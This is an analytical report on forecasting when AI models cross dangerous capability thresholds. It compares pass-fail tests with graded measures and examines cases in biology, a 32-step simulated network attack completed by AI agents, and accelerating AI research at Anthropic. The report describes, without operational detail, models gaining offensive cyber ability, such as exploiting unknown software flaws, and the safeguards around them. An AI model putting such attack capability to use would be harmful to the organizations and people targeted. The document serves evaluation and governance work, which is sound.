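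Errors in the estimated horizon affect forecasts less than errors in its growth rate. In March 2026, METR corrected a modeling mistake that had inflated its estimates for recent models, lowering some by 20%. If horizons double every 131 days, a 20% reduction delays the forecast date by about six weeks. The success rate a threshold requires makes a much larger difference. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50% but grew at nearly the same rate. At the original paper's growth rate, models would therefore take another 13 to 17 months to go from completing tasks of a given length 50% of the time to completing them 80% of the time.

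Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated that models would be able to do tasks that take a person a month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. Starting from there, horizons would reach 167 hours in September 2027 if they doubled every 131 days, or in February 2027 if they doubled every 89 days. It may be hard to tell which forecast was right, since METR's current tasks are too short to measure horizons that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

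Progress did not accelerate on every test. Epoch AI found that a single straight line best fit the scores on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, may not have focused on working under such tight limits. A forecaster who applied the faster general trend to this test would have predicted gains too early.

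Companies may also speed up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while progress at Anthropic did so only in late 2025. Each company set the industry's pace after it sped up. The industry's trend could therefore be a poor guide to when a particular company will cross a threshold, even if it predicts the best model fairly well.

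### How often a task follows a regular curve

A developer can also forecast capabilities from pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text before any further training. The exponential of the loss is called perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Researchers can reliably predict loss from a model's size, data and training compute, but they then have to convert it into a score on the task they care about.

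Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often that second step works. They went back to an earlier study of 46 tasks and looked for scores that followed a simple curve,

*y* = *a* exp(*cx*) + *b*

where *y* is the task score and *x* is the model's perplexity on a reference text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as the models got better at predicting text, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to project, or jumped suddenly.

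Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text for measuring perplexity could reverse a comparison between models trained on two large collections of web text. On a conversational question-answering test, one collection seemed to produce better performance at a given perplexity when they measured perplexity on web text, but the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code. They also compared two studies that used ten of the same tasks. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean curve in one study but changed direction in the other.

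Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments. In one study, scores on a reading test showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A study with a wider range showed a clearer trend on the same test. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable. Many of the models they examined were also small, with at most a billion parameters in one of the two studies.

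*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives a possible explanation for the mixed results. It cites evidence that pretraining loss closely tracks ability when the training data stay the same, even if the model's size and design change. A developer could therefore forecast a large model's abilities from small test models trained on the same data. But developers improve their data between generations, which makes the link less reliable for forecasts that cover several generations.

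Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task, so general progress is easier to forecast than any particular dangerous capability. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which training compute predicted the overall score on BIG-Bench but not the scores on its separate tasks. A developer extrapolating a single dangerous skill should first check that earlier models followed a regular curve on that skill or on very similar harmless tasks.

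### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

Even the loss can depart from its trend. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code and proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

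Someone extrapolating the old trend in January 2026 would have expected a fall of 0.156 to take about seven years, but at the new rate it takes one year. The new rate may not last, because it is based on less than a year of releases and OpenAI published data for only 13 models in total.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow period made the long-run trend look too flat, and the recovery makes the current one look too steep. Averaged over the four years to November 2026, the two fitted rates give a fall of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate. Someone who extrapolated the new rate could then expect further progress years too early. But the explanation doesn't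 rescue the earlier forecast, since a developer preparing for a threshold needs to know when models will reach it, whether they get there by steady progress or by catching up.

A break in the loss trend also doesn't necessarily mean an equal break in what finished models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, shares the company's own loss curve and explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a forecast based only on loss would have missed this improvement.

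In 2026, the two kinds of measure disagreed in the other direction, with a sharp break in the loss but not in two capability indices. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Tracking both measures is safer than tracking either alone, and a disagreement between them is a good reason to widen a forecast's range.

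### When a wide forecast is better than none

With errors this large, a developer can't use a forecast to schedule safeguards to the month. But a developer with only a negative pass-fail result still has to decide when to start preparing. If it waits, it is assuming that it will have enough time to respond before a system crosses the threshold. A forecast gives it some evidence about whether that assumption is reasonable.

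A developer can use even a wide range if it weighs the cost of being late against the cost of being early. Suppose that each month without safeguards after the threshold costs *k* times as much as each month in which they are ready but not yet needed. The expected cost is lowest if the developer aims to be ready by a date *s* such that

probability that a model crosses the threshold before *s* = 1/(1 + *k*)

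If *k* is 9, the developer should aim for a date that leaves a 10% chance of being late. If *k* is 39, the chance should be 2.5%, which puts the date at the early end of a 95% interval.

Suppose a developer with *k* = 39 had treated the levels that Pimpale and colleagues forecast as capability thresholds, and needed a year to prepare its safeguards. The interval for hacking began in April 2026, 14 months after the forecast, so the developer could have waited two months before starting. The interval for AI research engineering began in August 2025, only six months after the forecast, so the developer should have started at once. That decision is clear even though the interval is almost eight years wide. Negative results from pass-fail tests at the two thresholds would not have shown which case was more urgent.

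A forecast can be worse than none if people treat its central date as a reason to wait. Someone who planned around the virology experts' expectation of 2030 would have been less prepared than someone who had no forecast and started immediately. The stated interval may also be too narrow. The shortest time for an eightfold rise in Kwa and colleagues' interval was 16 months, but the later estimates implied 13 or 9 months. Given this record, a cautious developer should plan for about half the time that a long-run trend suggests, at least for safeguards that take few resources to start early.

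Updating the forecast after every new model also helps. In the eight-hour example, the original forecast was November 2026. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes was just over half a doubling short of eight hours, so even a developer that still assumed the old seven-month doubling time would have changed the forecast to March 2026, only about a month late. But METR published its first measurement of that model on 19 December 2025, less than two months before Claude Opus 4.6 came out. That might be enough time to extend an existing filter but not to build a new one.

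## Whether tests gave warning in biology, cyber attack and AI research

Between 2025 and late 2026, AI models came close to dangerous capability thresholds in biology, cyber attack and AI research. In each field, we can compare the pass-fail results with the graded scores, and check when the warning came and whether safeguards were ready. Anthropic's models appear in all three.

### Biology: tests that no longer settle anything

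In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. These were filters on dangerous exchanges and better protection for the model's weights. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model was over the threshold, but it could no longer do so for Opus 4, although it had not found that the model was over it.

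Anthropic's policy at the time distinguished rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test is easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails it is probably safe. A model is probably dangerous if it passes a rule-in test, which is about as hard as the dangerous task. By February 2026, the company's models were passing most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests were too easy to show that the risk was high. It called this the "zone of ambiguity".

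If every quick test is triggered at level 4 on some scale of ability, and the threshold is somewhere between 5 and 9, then a model at 4.5 and a model at 8.5 get identical results. Anthropic had expected it to be much clearer whether a model had crossed one of its preset capability levels. It had also hoped that a crossing would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case.

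Laboratory trials could in principle narrow the range, but stronger models arrive before the trials finish. If a trial finds that a model gave people dangerous help, that warning probably applies to its successors too, since they are usually more capable. But a finding of no effect applies only to a model that the company has already replaced, so it can hardly ever rule out the same danger in current models.

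Graded measures had given some warning. OpenAI's o3 had apparently matched a team of top virologists on practical laboratory questions by April 2025, a month before Anthropic switched on its safeguards. In one of Anthropic's own trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. These scores showed that models were improving at relevant skills but, like the pass-fail tests, did not show the score at which an amateur could succeed.

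A year later, Anthropic still could not say whether its best model had crossed this threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident about this for any model. It applied its filters anyway, which made the answer matter less. The company said it may analyze such questions in less detail when safeguards already keep the risk low.

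The verdict still mattered for a higher threshold, which covers help to expert-backed teams in making new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached it, but the evidence was mixed:

- The model was the first to nearly match leading experts at modeling and designing biological sequences.
- People who used it did better than before at writing a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus that scientists had already described in print.
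- In a trial where biology PhD graduates had to construct a catastrophic scenario, nobody produced a plan without critical shortcomings, with or without the model's help. Experts consistently produced largely feasible ones.
- Specialists who probed the model found it strong at combining published knowledge but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

The third result is a pass-fail verdict, and on its own it has the weakness that critics describe, since a plan with one critical flaw counts the same as a plan with ten. The other results give a better idea of what is missing, but a reader can't combine them into a measure of how far the model is from the threshold. Anthropic relied on its experts to judge that. Because the trials and expert probing took longer than the automated tests, the company ran them on an earlier snapshot of the model and used the automated tests to check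 that the final version was similar.

The threshold itself was also unclear. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave such teams "significant help" by making them more productive in general. It said it would probably revise the wording, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for new weapons. Rewording it is reasonable, since a threshold that ordinary office software might meet is of no use. But outsiders need to compare the old and new wording to judge whether the company clarified the threshold or only raised it.

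For customers, the safeguards were ready the day Claude Opus 4 came out, because Anthropic had begun working toward them long before any test gave warning. If it had started in May 2025 and needed the same twenty months, it would have finished in January 2027. Nobody can calculate the lead time, because nobody knows whether any model has crossed the threshold, or when.

The safeguards also had a gap. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters did not cover the company's exchanges with contractors for eleven months. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. After finding it, Anthropic raised its February rating of this risk, though to no higher than "low". No capability test could have found the gap, because it was in the safeguards.

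### Cyber attack: 32 steps and one late verdict

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to measure how far AI agents can get in an attack. The full attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 14 to 20 hours. An agent works until it finishes or uses up its token budget. The institute published results for seven models in March 2026 and for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

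| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Full attack completed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 10 million | 1.7 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | about 16 | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | yes, in 3 of 10 attempts |

The pass-fail result in the last column did not change for eighteen months, even though the average at a fixed budget rose almost sixfold and the best single attempt by any model completed 22 of the 32 steps. This is the clearest example so far of the critics' point that a pass-fail test can miss growing ability.

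The graded scores were much less helpful for predicting a date. At the smaller budget, the average rose by 8.1 steps in eighteen months, or 5.4 steps a year. At that pace, a model averaging 16 steps would need about 13 months to reach 22, or about eight months if progress was proportionally faster at the larger budget. Mythos Preview reached 22 in two months. Someone who waited for the average to approach 32 would have been too late, because the first full completions came when it was only 22.

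The same scores could have given an earlier warning if used another way. If all the steps are equally hard and independent, the formula from the section on graded scores implies that Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would complete the whole attack about one time in five, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, nearly half the time. Opus 4.6 never completed it. Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly half given so few attempts. The formula overestimated Opus 4.6's success rate, probably because some later steps are harder than the early ones, but it would have correctly led a cautious reader to expect full completions very soon.

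Even this warning came late for the public. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in internal use on 24 February 2026, before the institute published the older models' scores in March. That model may already have closed the gap that the March results showed. The institute and the developers had more notice because they had seen many of the scores earlier.

One pass-fail alarm did go off early, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber attacks in 2025, months before any model completed the 32 steps. This supports the defenders' view that a low enough threshold gives warning. It did not show how much warning to expect, and Google's threshold used different tests, so the time between the two events is not a measured lead time.

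Completing the 32-step attack does not itself mark a capability threshold. No defenders watch the simulated network, and an agent is not penalized for setting off security alerts, so success does not show that a model could take over a well-protected company. A real attacker could also do serious damage without finishing every step.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because its testers found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Instead of releasing it generally, the company gave access to a limited group of organizations that maintain important software, which may use it only for cybersecurity. Its safety policy did not require this. The most visible case so far of a developer holding back a model therefore resulted from staff looking at what the model could do rather than from a preset threshold.

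Anthropic said it was still developing the safeguards that would accompany its next widely available models. Restricting access gave the partners time to repair their software before a general release. That time was limited because other developers were building models with similar abilities. By the end of April, the institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete the 32-step attack, in two of ten attempts. The Decoder reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks called the newest models "a step-change in capability". Software owners who had waited for the first full completion before starting work would have had only a few weeks before a second company's model could do it too.

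### AI research: from "very low" risk to a threshold met

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns the pace of progress, so no single task can show whether it has been met. The company still gave pass-fail verdicts, which went from "not met" to "met" in nine months.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and judged the evidence inadequate, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

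METR's more basic objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A test for full automation would give no warning during that period. METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the outcome does. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had other evidence, including its own suites of research tasks and internal monitoring for acceleration, but most of it was not public.

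In the meantime, the tests had become less informative. Mythos Preview had saturated many of the most objectively scored ones, according to the April system card. That left Anthropic with performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and staff reports, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable.

The slope of Anthropic's capability index had increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. At the low end, a year's worth of ordinary progress took about six and a half months, and at the high end it took less than three. Most of this range was above the policy's criterion of a twofold increase, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, because it attributed the gains to causes other than AI doing the research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

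This was a legitimate reading of the policy, which also requires a plausible link to automation. For example, a single unusually large model could steepen the curve even if AI had not automated any of the research. But the decision then depended on the kind of interviews and judgments that METR soon criticized. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the pace may have first increased for a mix of reasons, with automation becoming the main one later. If so, the measured pace may have met its part of the criterion months before anyone could be confident about the cause.

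By August, Anthropic was using a factor of two much like a pass mark. Its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

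A reader who learns only that the figure is below two can't tell whether it is 1.1 or 1.97, and these call for very different preparations. With uncertainty this large, there is also no meaningful difference between 1.97 and 2. In this case the company had looked at the graded measure, but the public learned only that the figure was below two.

METR published two reports on 5 November. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic was almost four months late in announcing that it had met the threshold. At the doubled pace, effective compute grows about fourfold in that time.

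The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press, Chan and Huamani (2026) write that METR's researchers studied internal data for about eleven weeks from mid-August and interviewed employees. The data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for such work, though they give it free access to models.

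METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, so the pace may not have doubled. METR thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration.

The estimated speed-up depended on which models the researchers could include. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, traces the published figures. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and a card for one of the company's smaller Haiku models had put it at about 1.7. Including recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Outsiders, who saw only released models, had less alarming data and got it later. They could still argue that Mythos Preview was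 a single jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before.

METR's time horizons, the best graded measure available outside the company, were also becoming less precise. METR had stopped giving exact figures above 16 hours, although The Decoder notes that METR's tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment and colleagues published evidence from public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly while becoming harder to measure.

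Few experts had forecast this, and as with the virology test, the people paying closest attention had expected slower change. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Why outsiders could not check the result

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason because, if the evidence shows how AI speeds up research, publishing it might help competitors cross the same threshold sooner.

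The redactions still made the warning less useful because readers could not check how METR had reached its overall conclusions about risk. METR could state those conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers had to accept the central figure of about two largely on trust, as they would a pass-fail verdict. METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine them. Outside experts could not test other interpretations against that evidence.

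A company could publish some graded measures without revealing its methods. One candidate is how much more work its researchers get done with AI than without it. Cotra explains why this figure should rise much earlier and much further than the overall pace of progress.

Take the earlier example in which computing power and methods each improve threefold a year, for a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of improvement in one. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that this and human labor matter equally, so that with a fixed supply of computing power

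pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labor)

and tripling the pace takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range for the labor speed-up needed is four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and allowing for this brings the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve.

By the same formula, a fourfold increase in research labor doubles the pace of improvement in methods and raises the overall pace by only half. A measure of labor would thus have changed greatly while the capability index was still well below the criterion. But the square root depends on a very simple model of research, and the twelvefold figure comes from the kind of self-report that METR had criticized. Companies would need a better way to collect such figures, such as timing similar projects with and without AI.

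### An alarm based on expected progress

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of expected progress, not because of what it had "observed from current models" (quoted by Zinner).

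The company announced this alarm five days after METR had estimated that the pace had already doubled, even though an alarm triggered by a forecast can come before the event it predicts. The wording then went from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days, too little time for engineers to build a major safeguard.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a less formal warning on 12 September, two months before the company announced that it had met the threshold. His essay urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The timing suggests that people inside Anthropic were acting on the trend before the company's official assessment changed.

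The strongest protection against theft was not ready at the start of 2026. In February, Anthropic still described unprecedented levels of security as a goal for "moonshot" research, and its public goals of this kind were not binding. METR judged that the July models carried little risk of catastrophe, so this gap was not necessarily dangerous yet. But if progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic had about half as much time to close the gap as it would have expected from the old trend.

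### Decisions that rested on more than test results

The people who made the decisions in these three cases had evidence besides the tests. Anthropic's staff used each model every day, talked to the colleagues who had trained it and knew what was coming next. When they acted on a warning, nobody can tell how much of it came from the tests, so the cases can't be treated as trials of pass-fail tests against graded measures.

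METR agreed with the February risk report that the risk was very low, but wrote in its review that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

One set of 32-step results is still enough to prove that a pass-fail score can give no warning while graded scores rise, and the biology tests prove that a whole set of tests can raise alarms without showing whether a model is dangerous. Neither shows how often this happens. All three cases also come from fields where models did approach a danger level, so they include no examples of graded scores rising without that happening. Without such examples, nobody can say how many false alarms a developer would get by acting on every worrying trend.

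The cases are also not independent. They all involve Mythos Preview, and one company made most of the decisions. Another developer with the same tests but weaker staff judgment might have noticed much less.

Developers could make future cases easier to interpret with little extra work. Before looking at the scores, testers could write down what they conclude from the pass-fail results alone. They could then do the same with the scores, before talking to the staff who use the model. After a few years, these dated records would show which kind of evidence first changed the testers' minds, and how many months before a threshold.
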